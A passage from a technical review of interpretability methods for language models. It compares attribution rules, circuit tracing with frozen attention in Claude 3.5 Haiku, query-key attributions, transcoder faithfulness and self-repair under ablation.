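| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.56 |

AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP in BERT and Llama, but both methods that freeze the attention weights did better than AttnLRP in GPT-2. The pattern held at both model sizes in each family, so it is probably not noise. Arras and colleagues could not explain it, because the architectures share most of their components.

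The answer key also affects the scores. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence as correct, even when it belonged to another verb. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 Small on that benchmark, compared with 0.81 on the corrected data. This gap is larger than the difference between CP-LRP and AttnLRP in five of the six models.

### Why the results conflict

Two of the conflicts each occur within a single model, so architecture alone can't explain them. For BERT-base, CP-LRP scored better under leave-one-out on short film reviews, but AttnLRP scored better against the grammatical answer key on verbs. For GPT-2 Small, UNPACK did better with more pathways on names, but the methods that freeze attention did better on verbs.

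The tasks probably use attention differently. A classifier can often add up evidence from words such as "superb" and "dull", which is carried by the values. In the indirect-object task, the model has to select one of two names that are both available to copy, and the attention pattern already contains that selection. Freezing the pattern therefore shows where the answer came from but not why the model selected that name. Agreement may depend on both the attention pattern and the values, because the model has to find the right noun and then determine whether it is plural.

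The reference measures also test different things. Leave-one-out removes one word at a time, whereas the removal curves depend on how words act together. A grammatical label marks the word that should matter, but a model could use other evidence. In "many dogs", for example, "many" also indicates a plural verb, so an explanation that ranked it first might describe the model correctly and still score lower. The indirect-object test has the same weakness, although Chen and colleagues could compare its results with a circuit that researchers had found through interventions.

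The methods omit different pathways and estimate the rest differently. CP-LRP leaves out the effect of queries and keys through the attention weights, which is a serious omission when that effect determines the answer. AttnLRP includes it, but its linear approximation can be poor. AttnLRP's equal split and UNPACK's split into thirds are conventions that aren't based on how much each route contributed in a particular head, so adding a route can improve an explanation in one task and distort it in another.

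None of these studies compared all three pathways on the same model, task and reference measure. Running UNPACK with values alone on the same 100 prompts would show whether its gain came from values or from queries. Computing leave-one-out scores for those prompts would show whether the credit given to the right name matches the effect of removing it.

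## Dividing one neuron's activation among its inputs

Tracing credit through the MLPs also requires a rule for dividing each neuron's output among its inputs, because the neuron applies a nonlinear function to the sum of their contributions.

Suppose two words contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron's input. The sum is 2, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the output is also 2. Researchers have divided such an output between the words in at least three ways.

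- The proportional rule multiplies each contribution by the ratio of output to input. The ratio here is 1, so the words get 3 and −1.
- The softmax rule applies softmax to the contributions. The resulting shares are 98.2% and 1.8%, so the words get about 1.96 and 0.04.
- The subtract-minimum rule subtracts the lowest contribution from both, which leaves 4 and 0, and rescales the results to add up to 2. The words get 2 and 0.

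All three decompositions are exact, but they differ on whether the second word lowered the neuron's output, raised it slightly or had no effect. Removing that word's contribution raises the output from 2 to 3, so the word lowered it, but only the proportional rule gives the word a negative score.

The table adds two more neurons and two other measures, with zero as the baseline for the Shapley value.

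| Method | Contributions 3 and −1, output 2 | Contributions 3 and 1, output 4 | Contributions 1 and −3, output 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 3 and −1 | 3 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Softmax | 1.96 and 0.04 | 3.52 and 0.48 | 0 and 0 |
| Subtract-minimum | 2 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 and −0.5 | 3 and 1 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 and −1 | 3 and 1 | 0 and −1 |

The subtract-minimum rule always assigns zero to the lowest contribution, even when that contribution helped activate the neuron. In the last column, the second word switches the neuron off. The first three rules give the word no credit for this because they only divide the neuron's output, which is zero.

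### Integrated gradients and the proportional rule

Applying integrated gradients to a single neuron gives the same result as the proportional rule. The neuron's output depends only on the sum of the contributions, so at each point along the straight line from zero, its slope is the same for every contribution. Each contribution therefore gets its value times the average slope, which is the neuron's output divided by its total input. This holds for any activation function that outputs zero at zero, and it is the proportionality condition from cost sharing applied to one neuron.

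The earlier method DecompX uses the proportional rule, so it divides a neuron's output in the same way as the integrated gradients method in Kobayashi and colleagues' 2023 study of MLPs, except for constant terms. Yet Kobayashi and colleagues describe their own method as free of approximation and contrast it with DecompX's "coarse linear approximation" of the activation function.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tried the Shapley value, on ten short sentences in a very small BERT model. It gave similar overall results but took more than 15 minutes for a 15-token input, compared with less than a second for integrated gradients. They compared vector lengths, which have no sign, so the comparison could not show whether the methods agreed about which words contributed negatively to a neuron's activation.

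### How DePass works

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the softmax rule to trace each prompt token's contribution forward through a language model's layers. It first runs the model normally and records the attention weights, normalization divisors and neuron activations.

1. It splits the vector at every position into one piece per token of the prompt. At the start, a position's own token has the whole vector and all the other pieces are zero.
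2. At a normalization layer, it divides every piece by the divisor recorded for the whole vector.
3. At an attention head, it moves the pieces between positions using the recorded weights. If the last position reads from "France", some of the piece belonging to "France" moves there.
4. At each MLP neuron, it calculates how much every piece contributed to the neuron's input and converts these contributions into shares with softmax. Each piece then gets its share of what the neuron writes to the residual stream.
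5. After the last layer, it projects every piece onto the direction of the answer token. The results add up to the token's logit.

The pieces are vectors and exist at every layer, so an analyst can also use them to explain an internal direction. Hong and colleagues do this to find misleading text in prompts. The pieces can instead start from attention heads or neurons. Scoring all the neurons in one middle layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model this way took 7 seconds, compared with 321 seconds for removing them one at a time.

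Like CP-LRP, DePass gives words no credit for their effect on attention weights. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and note that including queries and keys would require tracking pairs of pieces, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pieces.

A token can still get a negative score for the answer. The softmax shares are always positive, but if a neuron's output lowers the answer's logit, its inputs share a negative amount. The rule can't represent a token that lowered the answer's logit by reducing the activation of a neuron that raises it, and instead gives that token a small positive score for that neuron.

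### Side effects of each rule

The softmax rule gives credit to words that contributed nothing, because the exponential of zero is 1. Suppose the words that contributed 3 and −1 appear in a prompt with 98 others that contributed zero. The output is still 2, but the 98 words together get 1.65 of it, and the word that contributed 3 gets 0.34. This violates the dummy axiom, and the effect grows with the length of the prompt.

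The split also depends on scale. Dividing a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change what the network computes. But the contributions become 0.3 and −0.1, and the softmax shares change from 98% and 2% to 60% and 40%, so the rule fails implementation invariance.

The proportional rule has neither problem, but its credits can be much larger than the output when contributions nearly cancel, and this growth compounds over many layers. Chen and colleagues use this rule at neurons in UNPACK, so they need a minimum divisor.

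Chen and colleagues criticize LRP because different propagation rules give different scores and nobody can say which is better. Their method avoids some of LRP's rules, but it still depends on a similar choice at every neuron.

The gated MLPs in most current language models add another choice, because the gate and the value have separate weights, as the formula in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) shows. The DePass formula has only one set of contributions per neuron, so an analyst has to decide whether the gate or the value determines the shares. In the film-review example, "very" contributes 2 to the gate and "good" contributes 5 to the value. If we ignore the gate's own nonlinearity, softmax over the gate's inputs gives "very" 8.8 of the 10 units, whereas softmax over the value's inputs gives "good" 9.9. (Relevance patching, the method in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the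 Neuron Basis* (2026), splits this product equally.)

### Testing the three rules

Hong and colleagues compared the rules on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, using Known_1000, a set of factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by". They scored the tokens with each rule, removed the highest-scoring ones, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed, as a percentage of its original value. In a second test, they kept the highest-scoring tokens and removed the rest, so a smaller change was better.

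| Rule | Change after removing the top 10% | Change after removing the top 20% | Change after removing the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.8% | 87.1% | 43.5% |
| Subtract-minimum | 64.8% | 73.6% | 54.9% |
| Proportional | 59.4% | 66.8% | 71.6% |

The softmax rule did best in both tests, and Hong and colleagues conclude that the results support it. They acknowledge that the rule is heuristic in origin, and they do not derive it from any principle about how a neuron combines its inputs.

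The results are good evidence that the softmax rule finds influential tokens in short factual prompts, but weak evidence that it divides a neuron's output correctly. This is mainly because the measure doesn't distinguish rises in probability from falls. A fall from 20% to 10% and a rise from 20% to 30% both count as a change of 50%. Removing a word that opposed the answer should raise the answer's probability, but the second test counts this as an error even if the rule correctly gave the word a negative score.

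This matters for the proportional rule, whose lowest-ranked tokens affected the answer more than its highest-ranked ones did. If removing the lowest-ranked tokens raised the answer's probability, the rule had correctly identified words that opposed the answer but received a worse score for it. If removing them lowered the probability, the rule had the sign wrong. Reporting increases and decreases separately would show which of these happened.

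The test also uses only the ranking of the tokens, so it can't show whether a score of 1.96 is better than one of 3. It also measures each rule's effects only after they have passed through 32 layers with frozen attention. The softmax rule may do well simply because no share can exceed 100%, which limits the growth of errors much as UNPACK's minimum divisor does. A more direct test would remove one contribution at a time from individual neurons and compare the change in output with the credit each rule assigns to that contribution.

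### DecompX and the treatment of constants

Two years before DePass, *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) used the same forward approach to explain text classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa. Like DePass, it split each position's vector into one piece per token and froze the attention weights and normalization divisors. It replaced each neuron's activation function with a straight line through the origin and the point given by the neuron's actual input and output, which yields the proportional rule. The researchers considered different slopes for different pieces, but chose a single slope because it is simple and keeps the sum exact.

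Modarressi and colleagues' results suggest that the proportional rule is much better than leaving MLPs out on film reviews, but barely different on a question-answering dataset. They masked the highest-scoring tokens and measured the fall in the predicted class's probability, counting rises against the method. The average fall on film reviews was 0.627 with MLPs included and 0.494 without them. On the question-answering dataset, it was 0.453 with them and 0.452 without. They did not test a softmax rule, so these figures don't conflict with those of Hong and colleagues.

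DecompX also had to handle biases, the constants that many networks add to a neuron's input. (The MLPs in Llama models have none.) If the neuron with contributions of 3 and −1 also has a bias of −1, its input and output are both 1. There are at least four ways to treat the bias.

| Treatment of the bias | First word | Second word | Bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it as a separate item | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
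| Leave it out | 3 | −1 | none | 2 |
| Share it out by the size of each contribution | 2.25 | −1.25 | none | 1 |
| Divide the output among the words alone | 1.5 | −0.5 | none | 1 |

Kobayashi and colleagues keep the bias separate. Modarressi and colleagues tried omitting it but preferred to divide it among the pieces. In the full model, they divide it according to the absolute dot product of the bias vector with each piece, so large pieces aligned with the bias get more of it. Chen and colleagues ignore biases and divide the credit among the remaining contributions. This gives the last row, before they apply the minimum divisor.

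Including the biases barely affected the removal tests. On film reviews, the average fall in probability was 0.627 with biases and 0.635 without them, and the differences on the other three datasets were also small. But in an example where the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, including the biases changed which words appeared to support the answer and which appeared to oppose it, without changing how the words ranked. Removal tests that depend on the ranking can't detect such an error, although a person reading the explanation would probably look first at which words support or oppose the answer.

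### Credit for "capital" and "France"

Hong and colleagues compare DePass with integrated gradients on the prompt "The capital of France is". They apply integrated gradients to the whole model, so the result differs from the proportional rule at each neuron. The table shows DePass scores for two possible next words and, for integrated gradients, each token's share of the total.

| Token | DePass, "Paris" | DePass, "known" | Integrated gradients, "Paris" | Integrated gradients, "known" |
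|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | −0.30 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| The | 1.20 | 1.91 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| capital | 8.94 | 6.00 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| of | 1.02 | 1.41 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| France | 5.06 | 1.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| is | 1.20 | 1.41 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

For the answer "Paris", DePass gives 52% of the credit to "capital" and 30% to "France", while integrated gradients gives 84% to "capital" and none to "France". It is hard to accept that "France" had no part in determining the answer, since replacing it with "Italy" should change the answer to "Rome". Integrated gradients also looks unreliable in another example, where the model continues a list of fruits and their colors with "red" after "apple". It gives 98% of the credit to the colon after "banana". DePass gives 29% to "apple", but it gives the most credit, 36%, to the first part of "purple", the color of a different fruit.

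The DePass pieces are the same whichever output word is being scored, so subtracting each token's "known" score from its "Paris" score gives its contribution to the model's preference for "Paris" over "known". The two logits differ by 4.50. "France" contributes 3.26 and "capital" 2.94, while the other tokens contribute negative amounts. "France" therefore gets slightly more credit than "capital" for this preference, even though it gets much less for "Paris" alone.

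These scores still depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. In "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", the two tokens of "Catalonia" get 6.16 and 1.27, a total of 7.43. If DePass treats "Catalonia" as a single piece from the start, the word gets 6.38, and nearly all of the difference goes to the other words. In another prompt, "Darrieux" falls from 6.05 as three tokens to 4.12 as one word, while "Danielle" rises from 1.30 to 1.85.

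Under the softmax rule, a word's share of a neuron's output can change when the word is split into tokens. If two words each contribute 0.2 to a neuron with an output of 0.4, the rule assigns 0.2 to each. If the first word is split into two tokens that contribute 0.1 each, the rule assigns those tokens 0.26 in total and the other word 0.14. The proportional rule would assign the two tokens 0.1 each, so the first word's total would still be 0.2.

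## Attribution graphs with frozen attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's circuit tracing replaces a model's neurons, so it doesn't have to divide a neuron's activation among its inputs. Ameisen and colleagues published the method in March 2025 and applied it to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. The method produces an attribution graph for one prompt at a time. The graph's nodes are parts of the computation, and its edges are the linear influence of one part on another. The edges into each node add up exactly to that node's input. The edges show what attention heads carried from one word to another, but not why the heads attended to those words.

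### How the graph becomes linear

The replacement for an MLP is a transcoder, a network that learns to predict the MLP's output from its input. It has many more units than the MLP has neurons, but training penalizes activity, so only a small fraction are active on any token. Researchers call these units features and can often tell what activates one, such as the name of a city. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token.

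They build a graph in four steps.

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, normalization divisors and MLP outputs.
2. They substitute transcoder features for the MLPs and add an error node at every token and layer. Each error node holds the difference between the MLP's recorded output and the transcoder's reconstruction of it.
3. They hold the attention patterns and divisors at their recorded values.
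4. They compute how much each active feature, error node and input token contributes directly to every later feature and to the logits.

The edge from a source s to a target t has the value

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

a(s) is the source's activation, and w(s→t) sums all the linear paths from s to t, which run along the residual stream and through the values of attention heads. Suppose a feature on an earlier word has an activation of 5, an attention head attends to that word with weight 0.8, and the head's value matrices turn each unit of the feature into 2 units of input for the target. The edge is then 5 × 0.8 × 2 = 8. Because the attention weight of 0.8 is frozen, the graph attributes none of the 8 to whatever helped set that weight.

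Freezing attention can make a word look irrelevant. One prompt introduces a fictional organization, the National Digital Analytics Group, and then opens a bracket with the letter N, which the model completes with "DAG". The graph shows strong paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affected where the heads attended.

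### What the error nodes absorb

With the frozen terms and error nodes in place, every activation and logit in the rebuilt model equals the original's. This would be true even if the transcoder were untrained. Suppose an MLP writes 10 units in the direction of a logit. If the transcoder outputs 8, the error node adds 2, and if it outputs 50, the error node adds −40, so the total is always 10. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise attributes the exact match to the error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoders fail to capture.

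A harder test is to run the transcoders without error nodes and let the model recompute its attention. In the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder matched the original model's most likely next token on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports a similar test on an image generator, in which transcoders replaced all 32 of the MLPs studied, without error correction. The images were qualitatively the same as the original model's, though not identical.

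*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines a graph's replacement score as the fraction of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes through no error nodes. For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61, while a set of single-layer transcoders scored 0.37. Both graphs reproduce the output exactly, but the second leaves much more of it unexplained. An error node has no incoming edges, so an analyst can't trace influence back past it.

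### Why the model says "Sally"

In one prompt, the writer recalls that they "always loved visiting Aunt Sally" and then begins a new sentence, "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally". In the original attribution graph, strong edges run from features on the earlier "Sally" to the "Sally" logit. The graph therefore shows that the model predicted "Sally" because a head attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why the head attended to that word instead of "visiting" or "sad".

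Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly a step backward. Researchers had already found induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by attending to whatever followed the current word last time. Here the current word is "Aunt", which was followed by "Sally" earlier in the text. The graph omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which acts through queries and keys.

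Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. They worked with a head's attention score for a pair of positions, before softmax. Apart from a fixed scaling, it is

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

where x_q and x_k are the residual-stream vectors at the reading position and the position it may read, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in either vector while the other stays fixed. If x_q is a sum of features with activations aᵢ and directions uᵢ, and x_k is a sum with activations cⱼ and directions vⱼ, then

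score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ cⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms with a bias or an error

Each term belongs to a pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. Suppose a query feature for aunts has an activation of 2, a key feature for an aunt's name has an activation of 3, and their directions interact with a strength of 0.5. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. AttnLRP would split this product equally between the query and the key. Kamath and colleagues assign the whole product to the pair, so they don't need a rule for dividing it. The resulting list is long, because 200 active features on each side make 40,000 pairs.

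In the heads that carried "Sally" to the end of the prompt, two kinds of interaction raised the score. One favored any name, and the other favored the names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues picked the heads that contributed most to the connection, between 3% and 10% of all heads. They then weakened the aunt-or-uncle-name features on "Sally", but only where these heads compute their keys. The values, which carry the name itself, stayed the same. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. (The test needed many heads, possibly because other heads compensate when one stops attending.)

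This is good evidence that the match caused the answer. The original graph attributes the answer to information that was still available, but the model no longer copied it.

The "Sally" token also had to receive the information that "Aunt" came before it. Kamath and colleagues traced this to another group of heads, in which a query feature for first names interacted with a key feature for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." They left out the effect of word order, which would matter if the text contained several names with titles.

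A single attention score can also combine separate matches between query and key features. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", Haiku outputs "Sue". The query-side "Mary" feature interacts with a key-side feature for the word after "Mary", and the aunt-or-uncle-name features on the two sides interact with each other. Interactions across these two pairs are weak, so listing the most important features on each side separately would hide which ones interact.

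### Which heads carried the influence

An explanation of attention is useful only if the analyst knows which heads matter for an edge. This is hard in transcoder graphs, because an edge can connect features several layers apart, and its effect can pass through many different chains of heads. Three layers with 12 heads each allow 1,728 chains that use one head per layer.

Kamath and colleagues therefore put features at every layer of the residual stream, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The features come from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few active features. Each edge then splits into a part that passes through the attention heads, a part that passes through the MLP and a part that stays in the residual stream. The attention part is a sum with one term per head, and each term includes that head's attention weight on the source.

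The method gave a clearer account of how Haiku answers a multiple-choice question that asks when World War II ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865. Haiku picks B, 1945. The original graph traced this answer to the letter B and to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but did not explain how the model identified B as correct. The query-key attributions showed that the relevant heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the key side. This feature interacted with the query's constant bias, so the heads tended to attend to correct answers in any context. It also interacted with features active when the model must answer a multiple-choice question, which strengthened the tendency. Kamath and colleagues tested this account by weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C, and report that the results supported it.

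The trace stops soon afterward. The "correct answer" feature received input from features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes obscured most of its input from other tokens. The method explains how the model found the option it had marked as correct, but only partly explains how it chose which option to mark.

In another example, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases the trace leads back to features on "banana", many of them generic noun features, which don't explain the difference. But the edges pass through different heads. One group attends to "banana" when the color fits, and another attends to it when the color doesn't. When Kamath and colleagues replaced yellow with red in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". A graph that sums over the heads and freezes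 their attention doesn't show this comparison between the color and the banana.

Ameisen and colleagues had already reported many cases in which the fixed attention patterns make their graphs "essentially useless". Kamath and colleagues likewise write that, for many prompts, the most important part of the computation is which heads carried an influence and why those heads attended where they did.

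### Scores without competition

Query-key attributions explain a single score, but the attention pattern depends on how the scores at different positions compare. Suppose "Sally" gets a score of 6.4, with 5 from the match on any name and 1.4 from the match on aunts' names. Another name gets 5, all from the match on any name. If these are the only two positions, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Removing the 5 from both scores would leave the weights unchanged, so "Sally" gets more attention because of the 1.4, even though the 5 is the larger term. If the alternative were a word such as "visiting", which gets nothing from either match, the 5 would matter most.

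Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their method gives the attributions at every position, including negative ones, but an analyst has to look through them by hand to find out why a head did not attend to the alternatives.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, account for the competition between scores in the softmax. They also begin with an exact sum for the scores, but they split it by the model components that wrote to the residual stream and the directions that the head reads. They then use integrated gradients to estimate how much each piece affects the attention weight after softmax, and remove the pieces in order of importance until the weight falls below a threshold. A piece that raises all scores equally doesn't change the weight, so its estimated effect is zero.

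When Gemma-2 2B had to choose between two names, their circuits averaged 215 edges, compared with 7,086 for an earlier version. The earlier version used a linear approximation of the attention weight and chose directions and components separately, so the competition isn't the only reason the circuits are smaller. The pieces are harder to interpret in larger models. Automatically generated descriptions passed a statistical test for 63% of them in GPT-2 Small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

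Kamath and colleagues use residual-stream features, which have another drawback. A transcoder replaces the MLP's nonlinear step, so influence through it is linear. With features only on the residual stream, influence has to pass through the original MLP, where the analyst can use only a local slope. They warn that such attributions may be hard to interpret or apply only to the prompt at hand. They also tried replacing the attention layers, and adding features to the attention outputs of transcoder graphs. Both accumulated more reconstruction error, and error nodes dominated the attributions.

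Explaining one attention score also doesn't reveal the rule a head follows. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied a head in Haiku that connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The query-key attributions for individual years showed a match between a feature for "1" and a feature for the other three digits, which suggested that the head works for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they tried the years one by one, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. They also looked again at the head that selects multiple-choice answers. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions, and it seems to have the more general function of finding and copying content the model has marked as relevant.

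### Keeping the freeze or removing it

Many researchers still freeze attention because it keeps the graph simple and exact. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds the same kind of linear graph for a Gemma model that processes images and text. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used this kind of graph to study whether Qwen-3 models prepare for a word before they reach it. They state that the direct effects are exact given the attention patterns and normalization divisors, and that the graph ignores a feature's contribution to either.

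How much this matters depends on the task. Given a description of someone who handles financial records, the largest model they traced continues with "an" because features for "accountant" are already active at the last word of the prompt. Much of the relevant computation therefore happens at one position, where the transcoders can show it.

Rhyme depends more on attention. When a Qwen-3 model nears the end of the second line of a couplet, end-of-line features activate and direct attention back to the end of the first line. Attention heads then bring the rhyming sound forward. The frozen graph shows this transfer but not the features' effect on attention, so Hanna and Ameisen tested that effect separately.

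Another approach is to replace the attention heads as well as the MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes Lorsa, sparsely active attention units meant to be easier to interpret than whole heads. In a two-layer model with both Lorsa units and transcoders, tracing produced a clear graph of induction, which the frozen graph missed in the "Aunt Sally" prompt. The model was too weak to show much else. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since built what it calls complete replacement models, available for Qwen3-1.7B. Their graphs have a separate node for each active attention unit and list the pairs of query and key features that explain where it attends.

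In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) changed the model instead. They gave every possible connection between two positions a gate that is either open or closed, and trained the model to close as many gates as possible while keeping its prediction loss within a limit. For GPT-2, the limit was 3.50, compared with a loss of 3.48 for the original model. The trained GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, fewer than one per reading position on average. OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, kept 0.44%.

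They then traced ten attribution graphs in GPT-2 and asked which attention connections carried each edge. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90% of an edge. Each graph took minutes instead of hours, because a closed connection has an attribution of exactly zero.

For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from "large" to "small" in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original model. With so few heads, Draye and colleagues could trace which features set the heads' queries and keys. Features for "opposite" and "large" determined the keys, and features for bracketed words had the most influence on the queries.

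The method still freezes attention patterns when it computes an edge, but it leaves far fewer of them to explain. As with removing normalization from GPT-2, a similar loss doesn't show that the original model used those five heads. The figure of 16.1 comes from one small model, GPT-2, on texts of only 64 tokens, because training transcoders for OLMo would have taken too much compute.

### Whether transcoders reproduce the mechanism

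All transcoder graphs, with or without attention, describe a substitute for the model's MLPs. A transcoder can predict an MLP's output correctly but compute it differently. The error node is then close to zero, because it measures only the mismatch in output.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example of this. The original network returns the absolute value of each number in a list, using two ReLU neurons per number. Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs plus one repeated input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a single feature that detects the whole repeated input and writes all three outputs, even when that input made up only 5% of the data. Training favors this feature because it replaces three active features with one.

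The resulting decomposition is exact but gives the wrong causes. The original network computes the first output from the first number alone. The new feature adds up all three numbers, so a graph that passes through it would attribute the first output equally to all three.

Olah reduced the problem by also training the transcoder to match the network's slopes, meaning how each output changes with each input. This removed the feature for the repeated input, although some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah presents the experiment as preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where features share neurons.

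*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests cross-layer transcoders on a small logical network whose mechanism is known, and finds that they can also rewrite a computation with several steps as a sum of one-step computations. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use helps explain why, because it depends on the length of all the vectors a feature writes, concatenated into one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, whereas four features that each write one of those vectors have a total of 4. The penalty can therefore be lower when an early feature writes a later layer's result directly than when a later feature computes it.

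Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible case of this in a real model. For a prompt about Copenhagen, single-layer transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. Cross-layer transcoders merged these into features in the first layer. The resulting graph is shorter and easier to read. But in the longer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other from layer to layer, and if the model really does this, the shorter graph leaves it out.

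Ameisen and colleagues also tested the substitute directly by changing activations in both the original and the rebuilt model and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. The effects diverged further over later layers, especially in size, which they think may be due to the frozen normalization divisors. Results were better in a more limited test, which ranked pairs of features by their influence in the graph and by how much removing the earlier feature changed the later one in the original model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72.

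Some of the mismatch may come from the transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) built MLP substitutes by keeping only the model's most active neurons and adding a small learned correction. Transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs about as well as some of these substitutes, but changed the model's final predictions more than any of them did.

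## Using interventions to choose between decompositions

One way to settle these disagreements is to prefer the decomposition that correctly predicts what happens when someone changes part of the network. Rerunning the network with that change gives a definite result, but the result depends on which other parts the experimenter allows to change in response.

Suppose an early attention head adds 2 to a logit. If a researcher removes it, a late head adds 1.5 more, so the logit falls by only 0.5. The early head's direct effect is 2 and its total effect is 0.5. The late head could be a backup, which writes nothing until the early head is removed, or a counterweight, which normally subtracts 1.5 in response to the early head and stops when that head is removed.

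| | Late head is a backup | Late head is a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Early head's contribution, normal run | 2 | 2 |
| Late head's contribution, normal run | 0 | −1.5 |
| Late head's contribution, early head removed | 1.5 | 0 |
| Fall in the logit, early head removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall in the logit, both heads removed | 2 | 0.5 |

Removing the early head alone can't distinguish the two cases. The Shapley value gives the early head 1.25 in both cases, the average of the 2 it adds when the late head is absent and the 0.5 it adds when the late head is present. So 2, 0.5 and 1.25 are each correct predictions for a different experiment.

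### Compensation in language models

McGrath and colleagues called this kind of compensation the hydra effect. They replaced the output of one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays. For most layers and prompts, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lowered the answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit. The model compensated even though DeepMind had trained it without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training and that some researchers had blamed for the effect.

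In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda removed single heads by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They used ordinary text instead of factual prompts, with a million tokens for the Pythia models and fewer for some others. Many heads in later layers had a smaller total effect than direct effect because other parts of the model compensated for the removal, but the compensation was partial and very noisy. On some tokens, removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Changes in the final normalization divisor made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as only a rough guide. Some neurons also compensated, usually a few at a time and different ones for different prompts. They concluded that the compensation probably had no single explanation.

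Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one, and that the late units are counterweights. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements as true or false, using pairs that differ in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to several values between their activations on the two statements in a pair, rather than deleting them. In the example above, halving the early head's output would make a counterweight subtract 0.75 instead of 1.5, whereas a backup that switches on at a threshold would respond either fully or not at all.

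Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 responded reliably to the change; 52 acted as counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Straight lines fitted to three settings predicted the responses at two further settings fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 (1 would be perfect). In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the two-name task followed the same pattern, all seven as counterweights. This is good evidence that much apparent repair is a counterweight weakening, but weaker evidence that all of it is, because they selected the 81 units for promoting or suppressing words about truth and falsehood.

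*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that repair involves more than one process. It separates weakened suppression from increased contributions by the remaining components and from changes in normalization. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, the increased contributions supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair.

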